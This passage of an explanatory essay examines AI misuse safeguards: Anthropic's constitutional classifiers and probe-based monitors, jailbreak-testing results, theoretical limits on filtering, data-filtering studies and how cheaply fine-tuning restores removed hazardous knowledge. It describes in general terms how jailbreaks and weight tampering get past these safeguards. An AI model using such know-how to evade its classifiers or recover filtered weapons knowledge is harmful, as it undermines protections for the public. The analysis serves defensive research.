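Anthropic argues that the demonstration was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal use it could retrain them and investigate accounts that keep triggering them. These points are reasonable, but a real attacker could also take much longer than a week.

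### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the next version of the classifiers. Further testing had shown that the first version was weak because it judged requests and answers separately. A request and an answer can each look harmless alone but be hazardous together.

Two of the attacks that got past the filter also made the model worse at science, though. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2 percent of the questions on a difficult science exam correctly, but it answered only 32.3 percent correctly under one attack and 49 percent under the other. Novices would have trouble using such answers because they couldn't tell which parts were wrong. Cunningham and colleagues are not very reassured by this, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find another that does less damage.

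The first change was an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Testers' attempts produced serious jailbreaks less than half as often as before, but the new classifier used about 50 percent more computation than the two classifiers it replaced.

To save money, the researchers then added a cheaper classifier that checks all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to the stronger one. The first classifier can raise many false alarms without users noticing, because each one only triggers a second check. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but its first stage checks only whether the conversation is about a high-risk subject such as biology, while Anthropic's looks for signs of a jailbreak.

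The last change made the first check almost free. As a language model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. A *linear probe* multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* stands for the activations, *w* and *b* are values learned in training, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The main model already computes the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. For one open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token and a small separate classifier takes about 8 billion. They average the probe's score over a short run of tokens so that a single odd word doesn't block an answer.

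On about 7,000 recorded attacks, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than using either alone. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that an attacker can manipulate a model's final answer much more easily than its internal activity.

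In the finished system, the probe checks everything and passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to the stronger classifier, and both scores count toward the decision. A rough calculation shows where the savings come from. Let the stronger classifier cost 1 unit per exchange:

- Cheap classifier first: it costs about a third of a unit and checks everything, and the stronger one checks about a tenth of the traffic. The total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43.
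- Probe first: it costs almost nothing, and the stronger classifier checks 5.5 percent of the traffic. The total is about 0.055.

The second arrangement costs about an eighth as much, which matches the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

### Which figures compare like with like

Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the first generation and measured all four designs roughly the same way. They define a serious jailbreak as one that gets the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

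| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per million test queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first (final version) | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's announcement makes the improvement in refusals look larger than it was. The company reports an 87 percent drop, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. But the 0.38 is the increase in refusals when Sharma and colleagues added classifiers in 2025, while the 0.05 is the share of all queries that the new system flagged in a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic that began in December 2025. The figures in the table are a better comparison and show a drop of about a third. The two intermediate designs refused even less than the final one.

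The advertised 40-fold reduction in compute is also measured against the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four designs. Compared with the first generation, the reduction is still about 29-fold. If the first generation added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run a model, the final version would add about 0.8 percent, close to Anthropic's estimate of 1 percent.

The two generations' attack success rates can't be compared directly, because the drop from 86 to 4.4 percent comes from the automated test of the first generation, and Cunningham and colleagues don't report the final version's score on that test. The closest substitute is the rate of serious jailbreaks, but it is based on very few cases. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the rebuilt first generation, and one in 198,000 queries, over about 1,700 hours, against the final version. If the final version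 were as vulnerable as the rebuilt first generation, testers would find an average of 3.7 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 queries, and would find one or none about 12 percent of the time. The final version is probably less vulnerable, but this test alone isn't enough to show that.

Anthropic also changed the testing conditions for the last two designs. It replaced half of the questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave testers sample questions with the marking scheme. The larger reward and the samples should have helped the testers, so they don't explain why the final version did better. The new questions may have been harder or easier.

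None of these testers found a universal jailbreak against the final version, but one may still exist. Participants in Anthropic's reward program did not find one against the third design in the table either, but experts outside the program did, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

### Changing the filter after release

In August 2026, Anthropic used the freedom to update that Wei had emphasized and cut the number of biology requests blocked on its Claude Fable 5 model by about 85 percent. It wanted fewer false positives, Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, but it continued to block dual-use work in fields such as virology.

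A filter outside the model protects only the traffic that passes through it, though. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic left those filters off for 11 months of exchanges with contractors. In the 2025 tests, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a software fault that let part of an answer through after the classifier had flagged it. Cunningham and colleagues found similar bugs and recommend testing the entire system as well as the classifiers.

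## The critics' case: no filter can foresee what a capable model will work out

Anthropic can edit its constitution when a new threat appears, but someone has to notice the threat first. Critics think this is a basic weakness of filters in general, whether they work on training data or on conversations. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A filter targets hazards that someone listed in advance.
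2. Nobody can reliably forecast, from a model's training data, what the model will later be able to do.
3. So a capable model will have some hazardous ability that is not on the list, or that it can build from material the filter allows.
4. So the filter fails.

Different writers have defended different steps of the argument, and Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) come closest to defending all of it in *UnUnlearning*, a Google DeepMind paper. They considered teaching a model that some knowledge is off limits, and objected that this "requires foreseeing the types of harmful tasks or use-cases ahead of time". They also doubted that anyone can work out in advance everything a model could infer from harmless facts. The second premise also appears in the press. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) write in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that it is hard to build guardrails with "no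 ironclad way of even knowing how some AI systems will act".

The first premise is mostly true. O'Brien and colleagues took their word list from papers on known topics, and Anthropic's constitution lists the categories it covers. A classifier catches wordings that nobody wrote down, and perhaps some neighboring subjects, but people still choose what it screens for. The other three steps are more doubtful.

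### Do abilities appear without warning?

The second premise draws heavily on *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), in which Wei, Tay and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted emergent abilities by extending the trend from smaller models. (The lead author is Jason Wei, then at Google, not Anthropic's Jerry Wei.)

Researchers have collected dozens of examples of abilities that appear suddenly as models grow. Typically, scores stay close to random guessing while the computing power used for training grows many times over, and then they rise steeply. Smaller versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, could barely add three-digit numbers, but performance improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

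GPT-3's developers guessed wrong about why it failed one test. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, scored at chance when judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The developers suspected the model's design and suggested trying a different one, but Google's PaLM later passed the test with much the same design and 540 billion parameters.

Wei and colleagues also found signs of gradual improvement on six tasks where an ability seemed to appear suddenly. Among the smaller models, the probability assigned to the right answer rose with model size, even while scores stayed flat. The researchers didn't think this explained the jumps or helped predict when one would come.

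Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned that observation into a rival explanation. Suppose a model's average error on each token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows:

error = (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative.

The chance of getting one token right is then p = exp(−error), which also rises smoothly. But many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If an answer has *k* tokens and the errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is pᵏ. For a five-digit sum with one token per digit:

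| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |

The model improves steadily on single digits, but someone who sees only the right-hand column would think it suddenly learned to add. (Errors aren't really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit, but the curves look much like the published ones.)

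They tested the idea on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of marking whole answers right or wrong, the jump disappeared. When they kept the strict marking but used many more questions, small models that had seemed to score zero scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They also produced apparent emergence in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

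But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two large exams with continuous measures, including one that Schaeffer and colleagues had used, and found that performance still began to improve only after the model's *pretraining loss*, its average error in predicting text, fell below a threshold. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some published cases of emergence were illusions, which still seems about right.

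I think the scoring dispute matters less for filters than it seems to, because a real weapons project is also close to all-or-nothing. Someone who needs ten steps to work gains little from getting nine right. A model's help could therefore become useful suddenly even if its skill at each step improves smoothly. Smooth improvement would let a developer who measures the individual steps see the danger coming. But both sides of the dispute study existing tests, and smooth improvement gives no warning about an ability that nobody thought to test.

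### How good are the forecasts?

Developers can forecast pretraining loss well, but predicting what a model with a given loss will be able to do is much harder. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) examines this problem.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that scores followed a simple formula based on the loss in 18 of them (39 percent). Only some of the other 28 abilities appeared suddenly. In the rest, scores fell as models grew, went up and down, or showed no clear trend.

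Another of their results is closer to the critics' premise because it concerns training data. Changing the task or the text used to measure the loss could change which of two training datasets looked better. Small differences in setup also mattered. On one common-sense test, scores rose and fell irregularly in one study and followed a clean trend in another. Some of this irregularity probably reflects poor measurement. One trend seemed to be missing only because the models in that study were too similar. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods might make forecasts more reliable.

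*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites more encouraging work, in which accuracy often follows a simple law under tightly controlled conditions. It also notes that training after pretraining can produce large differences between models that used similar amounts of computing power. This complicates data filtering because the developer has to design the filter before that later training happens.

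Researchers can still forecast results on specific tests. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six forecasting methods on the past results of 38 models, then predicted how well AI agents would do on three benchmarks, including one in cybersecurity. The predictions used a model's release date to estimate its general ability, and that estimate to predict its score. The paper warned that the forecasts might be too low, because the method ignored recent gains from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

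Human forecasters have made large errors in both directions, underestimating how soon models would do well on a test and overestimating what novices could do with them in a laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records. Most expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already matched one by April 2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked people to predict the results of a laboratory trial. The median forecaster expected 27 percent of novices with AI to complete the core tasks, but only 5.2 percent did. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest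 off.

So the second premise holds in a modest form. Developers can forecast overall progress and some particular scores, but they can't reliably say which abilities a new model will have. That isn't enough to establish the third premise. If nobody can rule out an unlisted hazardous ability, there may be one, but the critics need a further reason to expect it.

### Building it from permitted parts

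Shumailov and colleagues divide knowledge into basic facts, which they call axioms, and what follows from them, which they call theorems. In their example, anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A cat that is big and striped is a tiger, and something big and striped that gallops is a zebra.

Suppose a developer perfectly removes all knowledge of tigers from a model. The model still needs "big" and "striped" to recognize zebras, and it still knows what a cat is. A user can therefore define a tiger in the prompt as a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers as if it had always known about them. No data filter or unlearning method could do better, because this model is already equivalent to one that never saw a tiger.

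The example is a little too easy, because the user already knows what a tiger is and can explain it in a sentence. Hazardous skills are rarely that simple, and a novice wouldn't know what the model was missing. The model would have to work it out without help, perhaps from hints scattered across many documents. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) explores this possibility with harmless subjects.

Critics also make a more ambitious argument from history. The inventors of every dangerous technology that exists today started from ordinary science, with no instructions to copy. A model that knows the same science and reasons well enough could therefore derive the same results, even if a filter had removed every document about them. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove the ordinary science as well, and few people would have any use for the resulting model.

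This is hard to fault as a claim about what is possible in principle. But besides reasoning, the original inventors had laboratories, money, years of work and many failed experiments. Much of what biologists know had to be measured because nobody could have deduced it from general principles. A model that lacks those measurements can suggest experiments, but someone has to carry them out, and the novices whom filters are mainly meant to stop are the least able to do so.

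The argument is probably stronger for cybersecurity than for biology. A model with access to a computer can experiment by writing a program, running it and learning from the result within seconds. That may be partly why Moonshot's filtered model kept so much of its hacking ability. A data filter could protect for longer in biology, but how long depends on how well models reason and on their users' equipment and expertise.

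If a model re-derives something dangerous, an output filter can still block it before it reaches the user. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter requests and answers. Their objection to removing knowledge therefore supports output filters, at least where the developer runs the model.

### Does a missed hazard mean the filter failed?

If the third premise is true and a model turns out to have a dangerous ability that nobody listed, the filter didn't cover everything. It may still have worked against the hazards it was designed for, just as a measles vaccine can work in someone who later catches the flu.

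The last step needs more support. The unforeseen ability might let the model supply the listed knowledge too, as in the re-derivation argument, or the unlisted hazard might be so easy to exploit that blocking the listed ones makes little difference. Critics have to show that one of these is true for a particular filter and model. Attackers also have some reason to prefer listed hazards, which are usually listed because people know they work.

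Developers can also correct a mistake much more easily in an output filter than in a data filter, and once they have published a model's weights, they can't correct the copies people already have. The argument from unpredictability is therefore strongest against data filters on open-weight models, which is where supporters of data filters think they are most useful.

Updating a filter isn't a complete answer either, because the developer has to discover the new ability before an attacker does, and until then the filter may offer no protection against it. A broad data filter has a small advantage here, because it can remove text relevant to dangers nobody has thought of. O'Brien and colleagues removed a lot of harmless text along with the hazardous text, and some of that harmless text may have been relevant to such dangers.

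### Can a filter judge what a text means?

Some critics think filters have a problem even with hazards everyone has foreseen. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, distinguish two ways to filter the requests a model receives and the answers it gives. A *syntactic* filter checks the form of a text, for example whether it contains a forbidden word. A *semantic* filter judges what the text means or what it would do.

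A filter can easily check a text's wording, but a harmful text can avoid any given list of words. A developer could instead allow only requests and answers from an approved set, which would be much safer but would remove most of the reasons to use a language model. Developers therefore want filters that judge meaning, and Glukhov and colleagues argue that no such filter can be perfect.

Their first argument concerns computer programs, which models can both read and write. It uses *Rice's theorem*, a result from the 1950s. According to the theorem, if some programs behave a certain way when they run and others don't, no procedure can correctly determine for every possible program whether it behaves that way. Mathematicians call such a question *undecidable*.

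A perfect checker for harmful programs cannot exist, because it could be used to determine whether any program will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. To test a program, someone could disable its own effects and add something harmful that runs only after it finishes. Checking the combined program for harm would then show whether the original stops, since the harmful part runs if and only if it does.

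The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory and programs of unlimited length. Glukhov and colleagues note that it doesn't strictly apply to real computers and conversations, which are finite, but they point out that checking what a program does is still very hard in practice, as makers of antivirus software know. The result also covers only programs and similar instructions, so it applies directly to cybersecurity and much less to a paragraph about virology.

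Glukhov and colleagues have a second result for answers of limited length. It assumes that the model can follow any instruction about how to express its answer, and that the filter sees only the answer and can't know how the reader will interpret it. Under those conditions, a filter that never lets anything harmful through has to block everything. They add that a user who knows how can combine individually harmless pieces into something harmful.

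These assumptions describe some filters better than others. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the second result doesn't cover a filter that considers the request and the answer together, and they didn't study filters that read a model's internal activity. Anthropic's 2026 system does both. The problem with programs still remains, though, and nobody has proved that internal activity always reveals a harmful answer.

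Later work has extended the theory. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone could build a model for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful requests from innocent ones. In June 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt.

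These results rule out a perfect filter, but they don't show how often an imperfect one makes mistakes or how hard those mistakes are to find. The theorems apply equally to a filter that misses one attack in 100 and one that misses one in 100,000. If each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63 percent chance of getting past the first filter and about a 0.1 percent chance of getting past the second. Real attackers do better because they learn from failed attempts and share what works, so developers have to attack their own filters to measure how hard they are to get past.

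Glukhov and colleagues don't recommend giving up on filters. They want developers to treat misuse as a security problem, in which nobody expects a perfect defense, and to add measures such as access controls and monitoring of users. Vassilev similarly recommends constant testing, regular updates and plans for limiting the damage when an attack succeeds, so that a new attack takes more resources than attackers have. He thinks this is harder to achieve for language models than for ordinary software, because people can phrase a harmful request in practically limitless ways.

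## Do filtered models recover the missing knowledge by inference or by looking it up?

If capable models can infer what a data filter removed, filters should become less effective as models grow, even if nobody retrains the models. Researchers can check this by training filtered and unfiltered models of several sizes. The two main public studies found the opposite, with filtered models falling further behind unfiltered ones as size increased. There is stronger evidence that filtered models can look up what they lack, because they can use hazardous text as soon as someone gives it to them.

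### Larger models, wider gaps

Rathi and Radford tried to produce models with knowledge of biology but not of medicine, because measuring real weapons knowledge would have required larger models than they had the resources to train. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters.

A document filter has to keep or drop a whole text, even if only one sentence is about disease. Rathi and Radford's classifier scored each token separately, using the words on both sides to tell, for example, whether "virus" referred to medicine or computer security. In one version, the model still read the medical tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the other, software replaced them with a blank marker. The second version is stricter, because a model might learn something about a word just from reading it as context.

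They measured the effect as a *compute slowdown*. They trained a filtered model, tested how well it predicted medical text, and estimated how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. If the unfiltered model would need a hundredth as much as the filtered one used, the slowdown is 100. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 when the filter dropped whole documents and over 7,000 when it replaced single tokens. Both filters had less effect on smaller models.

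The 7,000 figure is probably less reliable than it looks. In this kind of training, the amount of text grows with the size of the model, so computing power grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. An unfiltered model with a 7,000th of the computing power would have about 1.8 billion ÷ √7,000, or 20 million, parameters. That is smaller than any model in the comparison, so the estimate seems to come from extending a trend line past the data. The 30 figure corresponds to a model of about 330 million parameters, well inside the tested range. It is also more relevant to current practice, since O'Brien and colleagues and Anthropic both filtered whole documents.

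On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models scored close to chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model in most other subjects, although token filtering slightly lowered biology scores. When they had to write answers, they used medical words but were nearly always wrong. One model wrote that bone cysts are "a type of bacteria". These results show little sign that the models had inferred medical knowledge from the biology they were allowed to learn.

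Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found a similar trend in filtered models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They trained these models for comparison with GRAM, their method of confining each dual-use subject to a removable part of the network. In the scaling test, the filter removed cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a little-used programming language, but left virology in. The result therefore doesn't directly concern the removal of biology, which is what most filters are for.

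For each model size, the researchers measured how far through training the unfiltered model was when it predicted text on the removed subjects as well as the fully trained filtered model did. Larger unfiltered models reached that point earlier in their training. The filtered models still performed well on general text and virology.

Roland and colleagues have a plausible guess about the cause. A small model gets better at predicting physics papers mostly by learning how English works, which it can learn from any text. A larger model has less left to learn about general English, so more of its improvement comes from learning physics, and only the unfiltered model is trained on physics text. If so, such studies understate the effect of filtering because they use small models.

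Both studies have gaps. Roland and colleagues trained only one set of models at each of the two largest sizes, and they measured only how well the models predict text. They also don't know how later stages of training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would affect the result.

### Falling behind while improving

A filtered model can fall further behind an unfiltered one and still learn more about the removed subject. Suppose that prediction error falls smoothly with computing power *C*:

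unfiltered error = a · C^(−α)

filtered error = b · C^(−β)

Rathi and Radford found that the filtered models improved more slowly on medical text, so β is smaller than α. Setting the two errors equal, we find that the computing power an unfiltered model needs to match a filtered one is proportional to C^(β/α), and the slowdown is proportional to C^(1 − β/α). Both quantities grow with C as long as β is between zero and α.

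Here is an example with invented numbers, in which β is half of α and a equals b:

| Computing power of the filtered model | Computing power of an equally knowledgeable unfiltered model | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Supporters of data filters point to the right-hand column, which favors them more with every row. But the middle column rises too. If a model becomes dangerous once it knows as much as an unfiltered model trained with 1,000 units, a filtered model still reaches that point, only later, at 1,000,000 units. A delay that long could be very valuable, especially if developers use the time to build other safeguards.

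The calculation assumes that the trend continues, which critics doubt. Rathi and Radford themselves warn that the trend could be "U-shaped", with filters becoming more effective as models grow to some size, then less effective beyond it. A sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that slip past the filter, or from a handful that a search tool supplies. Rathi and Radford want to see tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

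Leading models are far larger than the ones in these studies, and their developers also train them to reason through long problems. I would not expect any of the small models tested to deduce much about a missing subject, however good the clues. The experiments are decent evidence that filtering remains effective as models grow from small to medium-sized, but they could hardly have detected the kind of reasoning that critics worry about.

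A more ordinary danger is that the filter misses some of the material it should remove. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. When they deliberately added errors to their classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Roland and colleagues left half of the training data unlabeled, so the filter treated that half as harmless. The resulting model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 85 percent of its training.

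If a filtered model correctly answers a question about a removed topic, it may have inferred the answer, or it may have been trained on a document containing the answer that the classifier missed, which is a leak. With hundreds of millions of documents in the training set, it would be hard to tell which happened.

### Joining scattered hints

Even a filter that missed nothing it was meant to remove would leave hints in the remaining data. *Connecting the Dots*, by Treutlein and colleagues, tests whether a model can combine such hints, using subjects unrelated to weapons. In the best-known experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model on the distances between various known cities and one city that they never named in the training examples.

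This is enough information to identify the unnamed city. Suppose, for illustration, that one example puts it about 340 kilometers from London, another about 880 kilometers from Berlin, and a third about 1,050 kilometers from Madrid. The first distance places the city somewhere on a circle around London. A circle around Berlin crosses that one at two points, and a circle around Madrid passes through only one of them, Paris.

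This puzzle is easy with a map and all three distances on one page, but the model saw the distances in separate training examples, each of which adjusted its weights a little. When the researchers later asked about the city, the model identified it as Paris and could answer further questions that depended on knowing this. It did so without examples in its prompt or written reasoning, so it had combined the distances inside the network.

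In similar tests, models trained on the results of single coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased. Models trained on pairs of numerical inputs and outputs from an unknown function could define the function and compute its inverse.

So a model can still learn a fact after every explicit statement of it has been removed from its training data. I think this is the best experimental support for the critics' argument, but inferring such a fact is a long way from working out how to make a weapon.

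The model had already learned about Paris, so it only had to connect an unfamiliar label to a familiar place. A filtered model would have to form the missing idea itself. The fine-tuning data also consisted entirely of hints, whereas in ordinary pretraining data the hints about a removed subject are scattered among huge numbers of documents about other things. Finally, a few distances are enough to identify a city, but a few facts about biology usually leave many possibilities open.

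Treutlein and colleagues also found that models combine hints unreliably, and that smaller models do particularly badly on complicated patterns. This is reassuring about the models of 2024, but less so about later ones, because an ability that improves with model size could eventually change the trend in the filtering studies.

Later research on filters has used this finding without really testing it at scale. Rathi and Radford cite it as a reason to worry about the version of their method in which the model still reads the medical words. They also point out that their classifier looks for text *about* medicine, which isn't quite the same as text that makes a model better at medicine. Some passages may improve a model's medical ability a lot without mentioning medicine, and such a filter would leave them in.

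The obvious next experiment would be to train a large model on filtered data, let it reason without a time limit, and see how much of the removed subject it can reconstruct. The subject could be a harmless one, such as medicine. No one seems to have published such a result, probably because the training run would be much larger than outside researchers can usually afford. Until someone does it, supporters of filtering are extrapolating from small models that can't reason well, and critics from puzzles with a known answer.

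### When the missing text is in the prompt

Looking something up is much easier for a model than working it out. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of papers about the topics they had filtered out. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write questions that an expert could answer from memory, a non-expert would find hard, and anyone who had just read the abstract would find trivial.

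Each model took the test "closed-book", with only the question, and "open-book", with the relevant abstract in its prompt. The filtered models did well on the open-book version, as did the unfiltered one. Models with circuit breaking did worse, even with the answer in the prompt.

This result isn't surprising, because the filter removed certain facts but left the models' reading comprehension intact, and anyone who can read can answer easy questions about an unfamiliar text. There is little reason to want a data filter that prevents this, since the model also has to read unfamiliar documents for legitimate users.

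The open-book test also made lookup about as easy as it can be, because the researchers supplied the right passage and designed the questions to be easy to answer from it. In practice, a model would have to find the right papers, identify which are wrong or out of date, and combine the rest into something a person could use. A model without the background may search badly because, like a novice, it lacks the specialists' vocabulary. So a data filter might still hold back a model with web access, but the test doesn't show by how much.

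That remaining advantage probably shrinks as models become better researchers. An AI agent can read dozens of pages, learn the terminology from the first few and use it to search again. Wei expected the same, and said that Anthropic had also tried to filter this kind of data but had not gotten enough assurance from it.

Developers collect much of their pretraining text from the public web, so a search tool can often still find the hazardous documents that a filter removes. Filtering does more good when the material has since gone offline or came from a private source. It may also do more good when the relevant facts are spread so thinly over the literature that finding them is most of the work.

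A developer that runs its own model can limit which pages the search tool returns, or have a classifier read the pages along with the rest of the exchange. Rathi and Radford argue that a data filter would help the classifier, because a model that doesn't know a subject has to reason about it at length in writing. That gives the classifier much more to examine than a short answer from memory. On this view, the filter is useful even if the model can eventually recover the missing knowledge.

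None of this helps with an open-weight model, because users can connect it to any search tool or paste in the documents.

### The claim about Claude Opus 4

In an online discussion of Wei's post, one commenter claimed that Anthropic had filtered some weapons-related data out of Claude Opus 4's training data to bring the model below the company's risk threshold, and that it still did not end up clearly below. If true, this would be important evidence, since the public experiments all use much smaller models.

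Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) confirms the part about the threshold. The company could not rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or make weapons capable of mass harm. As a precaution, it released the model in May 2025 under stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold.

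One reason was a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The group with ordinary internet resources scored 25 percent on average, and the group that also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63 percent, about 2.5 times as much. Each group had eight to ten people, and each average had a margin of error of 13 points. Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more a significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was acceptable, but too close to the limit for the company to rule out the danger. Every plan contained critical failures.

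The part about the filter is harder to confirm. Anthropic's description of the training data mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including removing duplicates and using classifiers, but does not say that any of them targeted weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists measures that protect the released model, such as output filters, monitoring, rewards for reporting jailbreaks and vetting of trusted users. Neither that list nor the safeguards plan in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) includes a training data filter.

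These documents don't support the claim that Anthropic filtered Opus 4's data to get it under the threshold, though the claim could still be true. Anthropic could have used a filter and left the filter off the list because it wasn't relying on it, which would fit Wei's later remark that narrow filters had relatively small effects.

The test results are also inconclusive. On 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 did better than experts on 17, one fewer than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7. On long virology tasks that require planning and tool use, it did much better than Sonnet 3.7. A filter that removed facts without limiting general skill could produce this pattern, but so could chance, since a difference of one question means very little and Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. Measuring a filter's effect would require comparing Opus 4 with a version trained without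 the filter, and Anthropic has not published such a comparison.

Anthropic gave the models search and research tools in these knowledge tests, so lowering their scores would have been hard even with a good filter. This is a sensible way to estimate the danger, because a real attacker would have such tools too. On some computational biology tasks, models could get very high scores by searching the literature or recalling what they had read in training, without doing the analysis the tasks were meant to require. A data filter could have prevented some of the recall, but the models could still have searched the literature.

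## How much does it cost to train filtered knowledge back in?

Anyone who holds a model's weights can train it directly on the material a filter removed, rather than getting it to infer that material or look it up. In the main public tests, the computing for this has cost from a few cents to a little over $100. However, the models were small, and these figures leave out the data and skill that the training also requires.

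### How unlearning failed

Researchers first met this problem with unlearning, whose poor record is a large part of why data filters attracted interest. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearning removes facts or only hides them. Retraining a model until its score recovers doesn't settle this, because the retraining may teach the facts again. So they used facts that give no clue to one another, such as the years of various twentieth-century events. They made a model unlearn all the years, retrained it on some of them, and asked about the rest. The retraining couldn't have taught the model those answers, so any it got right had to come from information still in the weights. With every method they tried, the model regained at least 88 percent of its earlier accuracy.

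Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that training a model on data unrelated to the removed subject almost completely restored its performance on that subject.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed TAR, a method meant to withstand hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared it with seven other unlearning methods. Their original model answered 70 percent of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, and unlearning reduced that to between 24 and 32 percent, close to the score expected from guessing. After the most effective attack on the weights, seven of the eight versions scored between 57 and 71 percent. Fine-tuning undid the leading methods within 16 steps. The TAR version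 stayed at 36 percent, but it wasn't much of an exception because its output was often not fluent.

In 2024, Deeb and Roger called it impractical to filter the data and pretrain again. A year later, O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering still offered some protection after 10,000 steps of training the knowledge back in, which looked very durable by comparison.

### Evo 2 and what it still knew

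The developers of the DNA model Evo 2 had pointed to its poor predictions about human viruses as evidence that their filter worked. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, built a set of tests called BioRiskEval to see whether this would still be true after someone altered the model. (The lead author is Boyi Wei of Princeton University, not Jason Wei or Jerry Wei.)

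The researchers first retrained Evo 2 on close relatives of a virus but held back the virus itself. After 0.72 hours on one high-end chip, the model predicted the held-back sequences about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training. Retraining worked much less well across larger evolutionary distances. When the researchers held back a whole group of related viruses, far longer retraining lowered the model's error by about 20 percent in one case and made no significant difference in the other.

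Predicting what a mutation does to a virus is a more practical skill than predicting sequences. BioRiskEval measures it by comparing the model's ranking of mutations with laboratory results, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. Evo 2's score rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after 28.9 chip-hours of retraining, or about $115 at $4 an hour. That is close to the score of ESM-2, a protein model trained without a filter.

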